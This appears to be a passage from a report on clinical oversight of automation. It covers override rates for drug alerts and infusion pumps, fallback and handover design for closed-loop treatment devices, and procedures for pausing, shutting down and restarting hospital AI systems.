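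*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. They overrode 97.8% of alerts about large rate changes, many of which probably appeared while nurses were deliberately adjusting doses. Hard limits accounted for 68% of cases where an alert led to reprogramming, partly because nurses cannot simply confirm a dose outside a hard limit. The researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and had no data on whether the overrides were appropriate. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* (Marwitz, Giuliano and Su, 2019) also found that clinicians overrode most pump alerts, regardless of pump type.

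Even alerts that nurses usually override can prevent some errors. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reports that nurses at a Cincinnati newborn intensive care unit overrode 79% of alerts about exceeding a soft maximum. The other alerts led them to cancel or reprogram 2,093 infusions. Hard limits blocked another 160 attempts, some at up to 29 times the maximum dose.

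*Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pumps in Bogotá had a hard limit of 15 mg an hour for the sedative midazolam and blocked one attempt for 200 mg. It is hard to object to a block like that, but not every block prevents a mistake. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 blocks in their own data and found 15 real discrepancies. In the other five cases, nurses were probably running the pump fast to fill its tubing.

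Limits also protect only the infusions that use the library. In Cincinnati, 13% of infusion starts were in basic mode, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids that nurses needed. In Bogotá, 34% of infusions bypassed the library in its first year. An override log built from library alerts would omit all of these infusions.

### Drug alerts and whether overrides were right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of whether doctors were right to override prescribing alerts. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses usually judged the overrides from patients' records, using criteria written for each study. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts alone. Some of that variation must come from differences in the alerts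 and the criteria, so a hospital cannot assume that another hospital's figure applies to its own alerts.

Two of the studies show how little one can learn from the override rate alone. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in US primary care, after the practices had screened out many unimportant ones. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about prescribing for patients with poor kidney function.

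| Alerts | Override rate | Appropriate overrides in the reviewed sample | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, if the sample was typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 60% | 68% of 496 | 19 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 29% of 289 | 55 |

The override rates differ by less than a third, but the estimated rate of inappropriate overrides is nearly three times as high for kidney alerts. The estimates in the last column are rough, because the interaction study sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. Even so, the two sets of alerts seem to need different remedies. Most overrides of the interaction alerts were reasonable, which suggests that the hospital should improve or remove some of those alerts. For the kidney alerts, it should find out why doctors were dismissing good advice.

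### Too easy or too hard

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss true alerts as well. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure is lower than it would be for all alerts. But a doctor who overrode 50 alerts like these would, on average, dismiss nearly four clinically relevant ones.

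Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that examined the issue linked such overrides to more adverse drug events (injuries caused by medication).

Tailoring alerts to each patient would be a better solution than making every alert harder to dismiss. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a comparison of two commercial products run on the same patients' records. The product that tailored its alerts to details in each record produced 93% fewer alerts, yet was better both at detecting real problems and at not issuing alerts when there was no problem.

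A trial in 2006 and 2007 of an alert against prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, showed the risk of hard stops. The alert was nearly a hard stop, so doctors who still wanted both drugs had to take extra steps. According to Penn Medicine, 57.2% of these alerts got the response the researchers wanted, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The alert had appeared 194 times, so about one in 50 led to a delay. AHRQ also cites a trial in which a soft stop for warfarin interactions was ineffective.

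A hard stop is easiest to justify when almost no patient should receive the order, as with a dose 29 times the maximum. It is riskier for drug combinations that some patients need. A second person then has to be available to approve exceptions immediately, including at night, or the clinician who understands the patient best cannot override the software.

### Systems that refer cases to a person

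Software can also refer difficult cases to clinicians without waiting for them to object. It can abstain, giving no answer, or escalate, sending the case to a person before anything happens. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes a design with four layers. The first three measure how uncertain the system's prediction is, check whether the output fits the clinical context, and monitor for ethical problems. The fourth keeps humans in command. Roy has set out the design and its mathematics but has not yet tested it in clinical use.

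Nobody receives the cases where the model is wrong but confident, as with the prescribing agents that LaRocco and colleagues propose. In the previous section's example, 10 of the system's 40 errors were among the 800 outputs it did not flag as uncertain. If the hospital lowered the threshold for escalation, staff would catch more of those errors but would also get more routine cases, which they might start approving automatically.

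A hospital can check a random sample of the confident outputs. Reviewing 80 of the 800 would find one of the ten errors on average, which would help estimate how common errors are but protect few patients. The hospital can also require human review for certain patients, such as those on dialysis or with leukaemia, however confident the model is. Staff should be able to take over any case. The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an escalated case. If the action goes ahead after 30 seconds, as prescriptions did in Shanghai, escalation may make no difference on a busy night.

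### Measuring override from logs

To judge how well override works, a hospital has to compare its log with later reviews of the patients' records. Suppose a system produces 200 outputs, and reviewers find that 40 were wrong. Staff override 30 of the 200, and 24 of those overrides are justified. The 20% error rate in this example is plausible, since pharmacists in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* judged the content of 17.3% of 647 mostly high-severity alerts to be inappropriate.

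| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode it | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Staff accepted it | 16 | 154 | 170 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Four different percentages come out of this table:

- The override rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%.
- The share of overrides that were justified is 24 out of 30, or 80%.
- The share of errors that staff caught is 24 out of 40, or 60%.
- The share of correct outputs that staff reversed is 6 out of 160, or just under 4%.

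Sixteen errors get through and staff add six of their own, so 22 patients receive the wrong decision, compared with 40 if staff had accepted every output. Overriding helps a lot here, but the 15% override rate does not show it. A ward that also overrode 15% of outputs, but at random, would on average catch only six of the 40 errors and reverse 24 correct outputs. That would leave 58 wrong decisions, more than if staff had overridden nothing.

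Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of oversight as appropriate reliance, which means stepping in when the output is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. Measuring this requires reviewing accepted outputs as well as overridden ones. Many studies of drug alerts reviewed only the overrides, so they can estimate the 80% in this example but not the 60%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* is an exception because it covers 200 overridden cases and 182 that doctors had not overridden.

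Reviewing a sample saves work but leaves the number of missed errors uncertain. If the hospital checked 50 of the 170 accepted outputs and found five wrong, its best estimate would be 17 errors among the 170, but the true number could easily be from about 7 to 34. Reviewers should also judge each output before learning what the clinician did, so that the clinician's decision does not influence theirs. The hospital needs rules on who may see the results, since staff who fear blame may stop recording honest reasons for their decisions.

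A raw override rate is still useful for deciding where to look. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them break down painkillers such as ibuprofen slowly. Emergency clinicians overrode it 4% of the time, compared with 52% for those in family and internal medicine. The patients' histories may explain much of the gap. Across all departments, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had been prescribed such a drug before and 4% of alerts for other patients. Many may have reasoned that patients with a previous prescription had already tolerated such drugs.

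A sudden change in the rate also deserves investigation, although the cause may be the software. In April 2024, pharmacists in Shanghai revised the dose rule for a children's nasal spray. The system had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors corrected most of them, so the share of all flagged prescriptions that did not go ahead rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. This rise does not necessarily mean that doctors had become more willing to accept warnings in general. A single patient can also distort the figures. In Cincinnati, one baby accounted for 75% of a month's pump alerts.

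A very low override rate is equally ambiguous. The system may be excellent, staff may be afraid to disagree, or the button may be hard to find. The rate also does not show whether overrides took effect. The nurse's click on "disagree" would count as an override in the log, even though her patient's discharge date did not change.

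## How treatment devices hand control back to clinicians

A closed-loop device, unlike an alert, changes the treatment every few seconds or minutes even if nobody is watching. A clinician who disagrees with the device can switch off the automation, and the automation may also switch itself off when a sensor fails. The patient still needs insulin, oxygen or a blood-pressure drug, so someone has to take over the dosing before the patient comes to harm.

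### How a closed loop works

A sensor measures something in the patient's body. A control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates a dose, and an actuator, such as a pump, delivers it. The sensor then measures the body's response, and the cycle repeats.

| Device | Sensor | What the algorithm adjusts | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose sensor under the skin | Background dose of insulin | Insulin pump |
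| Ventilator with automatic oxygen | Clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin | Share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes | Gas blender |
| Automatic blood-pressure control | Catheter in an artery, finger cuff or arm cuff | Rate of a drug such as norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure | Infusion pump |

The algorithm can be very simple. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, review devices that control drugs for low blood pressure. One of them set the rate of the drug phenylephrine with this formula:

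rate in ml per hour = (10 − *d*) × 3

Here *d* is the percentage by which the patient's pressure is above the target. A patient on target gets 30 ml an hour, and a patient whose pressure is 5% too low (*d* = −5) gets 45. The rate cannot go below zero or above 60. More complex algorithms, called PID controllers, also use how long the pressure has been off target and how fast it is changing.

Some automatic adjustments leave the choice of dose to clinicians. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes a ventilator that keeps oxygen at the level a clinician has set from one that changes the level in response to a measurement of the patient. If the automation fails, staff using the first kind still know what dose they wanted, while staff using the second may have to work one out after the machine has been setting it for hours.

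### FDA's guidance and the international standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices, and its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) advises manufacturers on design, testing and labelling. The advice is not binding, and manufacturers may meet the law in other ways. FDA's website still listed the guidance as final in February 2026, when new quality rules for device makers took effect. A note on the document refers manufacturers to those rules but does not withdraw any of the design recommendations.

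FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the standard IEC 60601-1-10 or an equivalent method. The 2020 version of the standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2020), applies to devices that control a variable measured from the patient, whether the algorithm is a simple formula or a neural network. IEC planned a second edition for some time after 2024, so a hospital should ask which edition a supplier has used.

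Under the final draft of IEC's 2020 amendment to the standard, an opioid pump is a physiologic closed-loop system if it stops the drug when the patient's blood oxygen falls too low and restarts it when oxygen recovers, but not if it only stops the drug. Both kinds of pump can stop treatment without anyone's approval, so a hospital needs a handover plan for each.

FDA cautions that once a device makes the routine adjustments, the people supervising it have less contact with the patient and may lose track of the patient's condition. They may also monitor the device less closely, fall into automation bias or get out of practice. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* also mentions that the devices could give caregivers a false sense of security. FDA warns that such errors are hard to predict before people use a device in realistic conditions, so it recommends that clinical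 studies record what users do when a fault occurs.

### Starting automatic mode and limiting the dose

A safe handover depends partly on what happens before automation starts. FDA recommends entrance criteria, which specify the information about the patient, the device and the surroundings that the device must have before it begins automatic treatment. An insulin pump might require a working glucose sensor and a record of recent doses. Without that record, the algorithm could give more insulin before a large injection has taken effect.

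Many devices also switch between algorithms during treatment. An anaesthesia machine may use one to put the patient to sleep, another to maintain anaesthesia and a third to wake the patient. The FDA wants the screen to show which mode is running and when it changes, because a clinician who mistakes the mode may expect the wrong response from the machine.

Limits on output reduce the harm a wrong calculation can do. The FDA suggests limiting the dose, its rate of change and the total over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. Some limits follow from the treatment itself. For example, a machine that blends oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in air.

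A limit can also leave a patient undertreated. If their blood pressure keeps falling after the phenylephrine pump reaches 60 ml an hour, the algorithm cannot increase the dose. The FDA recommends that a device tell the user when it has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The device may be working properly, but a clinician then has to decide how to treat the patient.

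### Detecting the fault and raising the alarm

According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, clinicians may ignore a sensor anomaly, but a closed-loop controller that cannot recognise the anomaly will use it to set treatment. If a patient leans on a blood-pressure cuff, for example, a nurse can see why the reading has changed, whereas the device needs software that rejects implausible readings.

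Gradual failures are harder to detect than abrupt ones because a sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration still produces believable numbers, while a disconnected sensor produces no signal. Felippe and colleagues warn that drift can lead to persistent overtreatment or undertreatment while the pressure curve looks smooth. FDA's draft guidance did not list sensor failure or calibration drift among its sensor risks. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the agency added them after Medtronic and GE asked it to. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA, 2022) had suggested classifying devices by factors such as sensor robustness to help distinguish levels of risk.

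The fault detector also needs a threshold, just as a sepsis alert does. Handing control back after one missed reading will cause many needless handovers, while waiting too long will delay the necessary ones. *PQ-Neurolink* proposes a secure communication system for brain-computer interfaces. The system enters a safe state after three consecutive late or missing updates, or immediately if there are signs of tampering. It updates so often that three misses take only 60 to 120 milliseconds, but with a cuff that measures blood pressure once a minute, they would take three minutes.

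Successful automation can hide a patient's deterioration. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and the device keeps her blood pressure at 75 by tripling the dose of norepinephrine. The pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal. Without the device, a nurse would have noticed either the falling pressure or the need to keep raising the dose. FDA therefore recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. The final draft of IEC's amendment requires the device to show users the current target, dose and measured variable, among other values.

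When fluids do not have the expected effect, the device should alert a clinician to take over. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* compares this alarm to the warning an autopilot gives when it returns control to a pilot. The comparison omits the fact that a nurse, unlike a pilot already in the cockpit, may be with another patient two rooms away.

### Three fallback states

When a device enters fallback mode, it can stop treatment, hold the last rate or revert to a preset rate. Each of these can be dangerous, depending on the treatment.

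| Treatment | Stop | Hold the last rate | Revert to a preset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Ketoacidosis can develop within hours | Low blood sugar, if the last rate was correcting a high reading | Too little insulin during an infection, or too much if the patient's needs have fallen |
| Norepinephrine for low blood pressure | Pressure can collapse within minutes | Too little if the patient starts to bleed, too much if the last rate was a response to a false low reading | Far too little for a patient who was on a high dose |
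| Extra oxygen for a premature baby | Shortage of oxygen | Excess oxygen, which can damage the eyes, if the baby's breathing improves | Too much or too little, because the baby's needs change quickly |
| Opioid for pain | Pain returns | Breathing can slow or stop | The same danger, if the patient is already drowsy |
| Anaesthetic during surgery | The patient may wake | Blood pressure may fall if anaesthesia becomes too deep | Anaesthesia may be too light or too deep for that stage of the operation |

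Stopping the drug is usually the safest choice for an opioid, since pain is less dangerous than failing to breathe, but it is usually the worst choice for norepinephrine. FDA gives the example of a drug-delivery device that can notify the user and continue at a predetermined rate if its sensor becomes disconnected. This gives staff time to respond, but a rate that the manufacturer chose for an average adult may not suit the patient.

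When a sensor fails, a pump that holds its last rate keeps the dose constant, but an algorithm that keeps using the last reading can go on changing the dose. Suppose a patient's last recorded pressure was 65 against a target of 75. A PID controller that keeps using 65 will calculate that the pressure has been low for longer and longer, and will keep increasing the drug, although the patient's actual pressure may already be far too high. Felippe and colleagues consider reusing the last reading acceptable for very short gaps but hazardous for long ones.

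A device that stops receiving commands can also move through a series of modes. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a design by Kim and colleagues for devices that take commands over a network. In each round, a supervising computer sends a device a list of modes instead of a single command. If the next message does not arrive, the device moves to the next mode on the list, and when the list runs out, it enters a fail-safe mode. A pump could use such a list to hold its rate briefly before changing to a preset one, so a momentary network fault would not interrupt treatment.

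The choice of fallback state should also account for who is nearby. An anaesthetist in the operating theatre can correct an unsuitable dose quickly. On a ward at night, the same dose may continue until a nurse answers the alarm and finds a doctor to prescribe a new one.

### Taking over and going back to automatic

The FDA recommends that a device's fallback mode not obstruct a user who wants to take over. Manufacturers should consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the necessary controls and what training they need. For example, a nurse may hear a pump's alarm but be unable to change its rate without the passcode.

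The clinician also needs to know what the device has been doing. FDA's list includes how much drug it gave in automatic mode, the history of the patient's vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. A message that reads only "sensor error" leaves her to work out the rest. If the device had been raising the dose for an hour, the patient may have a new problem that the last few readings do not show.

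A manufacturer may rely on users as a safety measure, with instructions that tell them to recognise a dangerous situation and step in. FDA says the manufacturer should then provide test results showing that this is adequate protection. Hospitals could ask for the same results before buying the device. They should check whether the people tested had other patients to look after.

FDA also suggests using simulations to let trainees experience automation failures, missed warnings and their own complacency. These simulations could help staff maintain their skill at choosing doses.

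Returning to automatic mode also carries a risk. Suppose an insulin pump loses its sensor signal and a nurse gives six units by injection. When the signal returns an hour later, the patient's glucose is still high because much of the injection has yet to act. An algorithm with no record of the six units could give more insulin and lower the patient's glucose dangerously. FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter the treatment given in the meantime, so that its limits on total dose still work. Staff should also confirm that they have corrected the original fault, or the device may hand control back again within minutes.

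The FDA advises manufacturers to keep a log of mode changes, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervened. Investigators need these records if a patient is harmed. Hospitals can also use them to count handovers that went well, which staff would rarely report.

### When the alarm comes too late

A working alarm and a willing nurse may still not protect the patient if the handover takes too long. Consider an invented patient in intensive care whose mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, is 75 mmHg. Her doctors regard 60 as the lowest safe level. The blood-pressure sensor fails, the pump stops her norepinephrine, and her pressure starts to fall by 3 mmHg a minute. The time available is

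(75 − 60) / 3 = 5 minutes.

Staff need one minute to notice the alarm, two to reach the bedside and one to restart the drug by hand. If the alarm sounds immediately, they restart the drug after four minutes, when the pressure is 63, with one minute to spare. If the alarm is two minutes late, they restart it one minute too late, when the pressure is 57.

Even the prompt alarm is less safe than it looks, because drugs take time to work. Felippe and colleagues give a delay of one to three minutes for a rapid dose of phenylephrine and three to five minutes for a change in a norepinephrine infusion. The last two columns show what the patient's pressure would be if it kept falling at the same rate until the drug took effect.

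| When the alarm sounds | When staff act | Pressure when they act | Pressure if the drug works after 1 minute | Pressure if it works after 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4 min | 63 | 60 | 54 |
| After 1 minute | 5 min | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| After 2 minutes | 6 min | 57 | 54 | 48 |
| When pressure reaches 65 | 7 min 20 s | 53 | 50 | 44 |

The last row assumes a separate monitor is still measuring the pressure. The failed sensor cannot trigger a low-pressure alarm, and if its reading has frozen at 75, the screen will look reassuring. A backup arm cuff may not help much. If it measures every five minutes and took a reading just before the fault, its next reading will be 60. Staff who respond to that reading will act after nine minutes, when the pressure has fallen to 48.

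In this case, a better fallback state would help more than a faster alarm. Suppose the pump holds its last rate, and the patient's blood pressure falls by only 1 mmHg a minute because she is slowly losing blood. Staff then have 15 minutes. If they respond to an immediate alarm and the drug takes three minutes to work, her pressure will be 68 mmHg when it takes effect. If the alarm comes two minutes late, it will be 66 mmHg.

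The calculation is useful for planning, although real patients' pressure does not fall in a straight line and 60 is not a safe level for everyone. A hospital can time how long staff take to respond on a night shift, add the time the drug needs to work and compare the total with how long the device can keep the patient safe in fallback mode. If the total is longer, the hospital could place more staff nearby, choose a different fallback state or avoid automatic mode on that ward.

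### Evidence from trials

In most trials of blood-pressure devices, automation kept pressure closer to its target than manual dosing did. In their review of several types of controller, Felippe and colleagues report that clinicians usually take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure, and that patients on norepinephrine spend about half their treatment time outside the target range.

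| Controller | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PID control of norepinephrine, in major surgery and critical care | Low pressure for under 2% of the time | 12% to 26% with manual control |
| A system giving four drugs, in cardiac surgery | Within 20% of target for 79.4% of the time | 65.5% with manual control |
| A two-drug system that also reacted to the pressure trend, in caesarean deliveries | Typical error of 13.1% | 9.5% for the simpler version |

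The PID systems probably succeeded partly because they took readings from a catheter in an artery. The more complex two-drug system did worse than its predecessor. The reviewers think it reacted to noise in the finger-cuff signal as if it were a real change in the patient's blood pressure, and so gave doses that overshot. Hospitals should therefore not assume that a more sophisticated algorithm will need fewer handovers, especially if its sensor is less reliable.

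These averages show little about what happens when a person takes over. The clearest figure comes from an early system that switched phenylephrine on when blood pressure fell below the patient's baseline and off when it rose above. It kept 94.6% of readings within 20% of the target, but staff had to interrupt it and take over in 7 of 60 patients, mainly because shivering disturbed the cuff.

Two studies in the review also documented communication failures between the controlling software and the pump. Such a failure can leave the pump running at an outdated rate even when the sensor and the algorithm both work. Felippe and colleagues found that researchers often described alarm handling and takeover time without measuring them. They recommend reporting how often and why clinicians overrode the device, how quickly they answered alarms and how long recovery took.

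The trials therefore support automatic control while the device is working and staff are supervising it, but they do not establish how safe the handover is. An anaesthetist is normally in the room during an operation, so the results may not apply to a ward. They also may not apply to insulin or oxygen devices, which have different sensors and allow different amounts of time to respond. The reviewers did not pool the results or formally assess the risk of bias.

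Alternatively, the device can propose each change and wait for a clinician to confirm it. This keeps a person in control but brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove. It might suit a drug whose dose changes a few times a day, but with norepinephrine, the patient's blood pressure could fall while the device waits.

Simulation could fill some of the gap in the evidence. The FDA describes tests that connect the actual device to a computer model of a patient, so researchers can make a sensor fail without endangering anyone. They could add a nurse who has other tasks to do, measure how long the nurse takes to restore treatment, and repeat the test with different alarms and fallback states.

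### Controllers that learn from data

The systems in these trials mostly used thresholds, formulas or written rules. A controller can instead learn from patients' records how to set the dose. FDA says its guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and asks manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of such controllers with it. But it does ask them to describe the model, how they trained it and how well the training data represent the patients who will use the device.

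Later reviews raise the issue but do not settle it. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) warns that a model error can directly change the treatment in devices that automatically stimulate the nervous system. Felippe and colleagues expect learned and adaptive controllers to enter blood-pressure treatment, and argue that these controllers will need the same reliable sensors, transparent logic and safe fallback as existing ones.

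Learned controllers may make fault detection harder. A model trained mostly on adults with healthy kidneys could calculate an unsuitable dose for a patient on dialysis while every sensor and pump works normally. A fallback mode that starts only when a component fails would not protect that patient. The device would also need to check whether the patient resembles those in its training data, and keep automatic mode off if not.

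Fixed limits work with any kind of algorithm, as long as they sit outside the learned model. A pump with a maximum rate of 60 ml an hour can block a request for 90 whether the request came from a formula or a neural network. But a retrained model may behave differently within those limits, so staff may no longer recognise when it is failing. The hospital would then need to repeat its takeover drills before using the new version on patients.

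## How a hospital pauses or shuts down an AI system

An override changes one decision but leaves the system running for the next patient. If the system itself is faulty, the hospital has to pause it or shut it down, and staff then need another way to do the work.

### Six levels of stopping

A hospital rarely has to switch off an entire AI system. For example, an AI agent might sort patients' messages, draft replies and send the routine ones. If some replies are wrong, staff can stop the agent from sending replies but let it keep sorting messages. The table lists six levels at which a hospital could stop such a system.

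| What stops | Who can act | Target time | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's work for one patient | The patient's nurse or doctor | Seconds | The system for everyone else |
| The system on one unit | The nurse in charge of the unit | 5 minutes | The system on other units |
| One function, such as sending replies | The duty manager | 15 minutes | Sorting and drafting |
| One model version | The hospital's technical owner, with the vendor | Hours | The previous version, if the vendor has kept it |
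| The whole product | The duty manager | 15 minutes | The record system and other products |
| The vendor's connection | On-call IT security staff | 15 minutes | Software that works without that vendor |

The roles and times are suggestions. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), reports that hospitals have no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when they use clinical AI.

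It is usually best to stop only as much of the product as is needed to contain the fault, because this disrupts other patients' care the least. But if nobody can tell where the fault lies, the duty manager should stop the whole product first and narrow the stop later.

Whether a hospital can go back to an earlier model version depends on the vendor. A company that runs one version for all its customers may be unable to restore the old one for a single hospital, so the hospital and vendor should settle this in the contract before launch. Cutting the vendor's connection is quick, but it disables everything the vendor supplies over that link and may not stop text messages already waiting on the vendor's servers.

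Staff also have to know which AI tools the hospital is running. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with the name of the person accountable for each. CommonSpirit Health, a US system of 150 hospitals, tracks 260 active AI tools, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A duty manager could not remember how to stop that many, so the inventory should include instructions for stopping each one, and staff should have a copy they can read when the network is down.

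### A named person on every shift

Committees can keep bad tools out of a hospital. CommonSpirit's 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI and dropped a vendor of note-writing software that could not meet its requirements on patient data. But a committee cannot respond at 3 a.m. when an agent starts sending patients the wrong instructions.

Each shift needs one named person with authority to pause any clinical AI system. That person also needs to be free to pause a system without first proving it is at fault, since proof may take days. If the policy gives this authority only to "clinical leadership", a nurse who sees a problem has to work out whom to call, and each manager may assume that another will decide.

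A nervous manager might pause a useful system too often. Some sepsis alerts appear to save lives, so a needless pause can do harm. Let *p* be the chance that the system is faulty, *h* the harm it does per hour if it is, and *b* the benefit per hour if it is working properly. Pausing is the better choice when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If a fault would do ten times as much harm per hour as the working system does good, pausing makes sense once the chance of a fault exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A manager will never know these numbers exactly, but the comparison shows why she should not wait until a fault is more likely than not. The hospital can limit the harm from a mistaken pause by having a second person review every pause within a few hours.

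Restarting an AI system should require more authority than pausing it. If a vendor's helpline staff could talk the duty manager into switching the system back on, the pause would offer little protection.

### Triggers fixed before launch

Joyce and colleagues recommend that, before introducing a tool, the team responsible define its safety measures and thresholds and a plan for pausing or disabling it. The thresholds should cover errors, safety events and drift, which is a change in performance as patients, data or working practices change. The team should set them early because people who have spent a year introducing a tool will be tempted to explain away its first failures.

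A single case can be enough to pause an AI function if a patient is seriously harmed and the system may have contributed. The hospital pauses the function first and then investigates. For errors and drift, the threshold is based on a count over time. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests pausing an inbox agent if an unusual share of messages goes to an unexpected destination, or an insurance agent if approval rates for one insurer move well away from normal. It also advises that clinical and technical staff choose these triggers together rather than leave them to the vendor.

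A threshold has to allow for chance variation. Suppose an inbox agent handles 100 messages a day and normally sends 2% of them to an unexpected destination. The table compares two triggers, assuming that messages are independent of one another.

| Pause if this many go astray in a day | Needless pauses in 30 days | Chance of a pause on a day when the true rate is 5% | Chance when it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
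| 4 or more | About 4 | 74% | 99% |
| 6 or more | About 0.5 | 38% | 94% |

The lower threshold would interrupt work about once a week when nothing was wrong, and staff might start ignoring the interruptions. The higher one would miss a moderate fault on most days, although it would probably catch one that lasted several days. A hospital could use both, having a person check the messages after four strays and pausing the agent automatically after six.

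Counts like these miss errors that a computer can't detect automatically. Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, described a summarising tool that read a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". No routing threshold would have caught that error, so people have to read a random sample of outputs, and staff need a quick way to report odd ones.

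The plan should also list events that call for a pause or a new review even when nothing has gone wrong. Joyce and colleagues recommend checking vendors' updates for changes in risk, and reassigning responsibility when the accountable person leaves. Without these steps, a hospital can end up using a new model that nobody is accountable for.

### Working without the tool

Staff may not notice when alerts stop, because a screen with no sepsis warnings looks the same whether every patient is well or the software is off. The notice of a pause should therefore appear where the alerts normally would, and the nurse in charge should repeat it at each handover until the pause ends. The notice should include what has stopped, when it stopped, what to do instead and whom to call.

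Joyce and colleagues want a substitute workflow in place before launch. If a sepsis alert is turned off, for example, nurses might screen each patient by hand every four hours. At three minutes per patient, screening a ward of 30 would take 90 minutes of every four hours, or more than a third of one nurse's time. A hospital that had cut a nursing post because the software saved that time would not have the staff to carry out the plan.

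The same weakness appears when technology fails without anyone choosing to switch it off. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the independent patient safety organisation ECRI, ranks unpreparedness for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information, second for 2026. The ranking rests on ECRI's judgement, informed by incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests. The warning covers all electronic systems, but it applies with some force to AI, because a hospital that cannot work without a tool cannot in practice switch it off, even if it has the button and the authority to do so.

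Cyberattacks, power failures and faults at an outside vendor can take hospital systems offline. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* warns that staff then have to use unfamiliar paper procedures under pressure, without the tools they rely on. It recommends plans that match how each department works, and exercises that include long outages and partial failures.

A drill for a partial system failure is the closest rehearsal for an AI shutdown. Everybody notices when the whole record system goes down, but if only the AI tool stops, the screens still work and some staff will carry on as though it were running. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, suggested drills for digital darkness once or twice a year. A hospital could add an AI shutdown to one of these drills at little extra cost.

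*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends at least one tabletop exercise in which staff activate the stop and talk through the substitute workflow. The exercise may reveal that a pause does not reach every part of the system, or that the workflow depends on a job nobody does at night or at weekends. Discussion alone will not show how long the work takes, so a ward also has to do without the tool for a few hours while extra staff stand by. The hospital should time how long it takes to reach the duty manager, to stop the system and to switch patients to the substitute workflow.

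### Patients already affected, and starting again

Pausing a system protects future patients, but the hospital still has to find those affected since the fault began, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. Suppose a laboratory changes the code for a blood test and a sepsis model stops receiving the results. Staff can easily find patients with false alerts in the log. Patients who should have had an alert but did not are in more danger, and staff can find them only by searching the records for low blood pressure, positive cultures or late antibiotics. Staff should start with patients who are still in hospital or still taking a drug that the system recommended.

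Before restarting the system, the hospital needs to know what went wrong and to test the repair on the cases that failed. It should also test the repair on some ordinary cases, because a repair can break something else. The system can then run without anyone acting on its outputs, before it returns to use in one unit and later in the others.

Joyce and colleagues advise having separate teams run and oversee a tool, with no shared members if possible. Restarting a tool after a shutdown should require the overseers' approval, because the people running it are the most eager to bring it back. After a brief pause with an obvious cause, such as a network fault, approval from the duty manager and the technical owner may be enough.

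An agent that has been off for six hours may also have hundreds of tasks waiting, some of them based on outdated information. A patient who asked for an appointment in the morning may have gone to the emergency department by the afternoon. Staff should clear or recheck the queue before the agent starts on it.

### Tools that hospitals dropped in 2025

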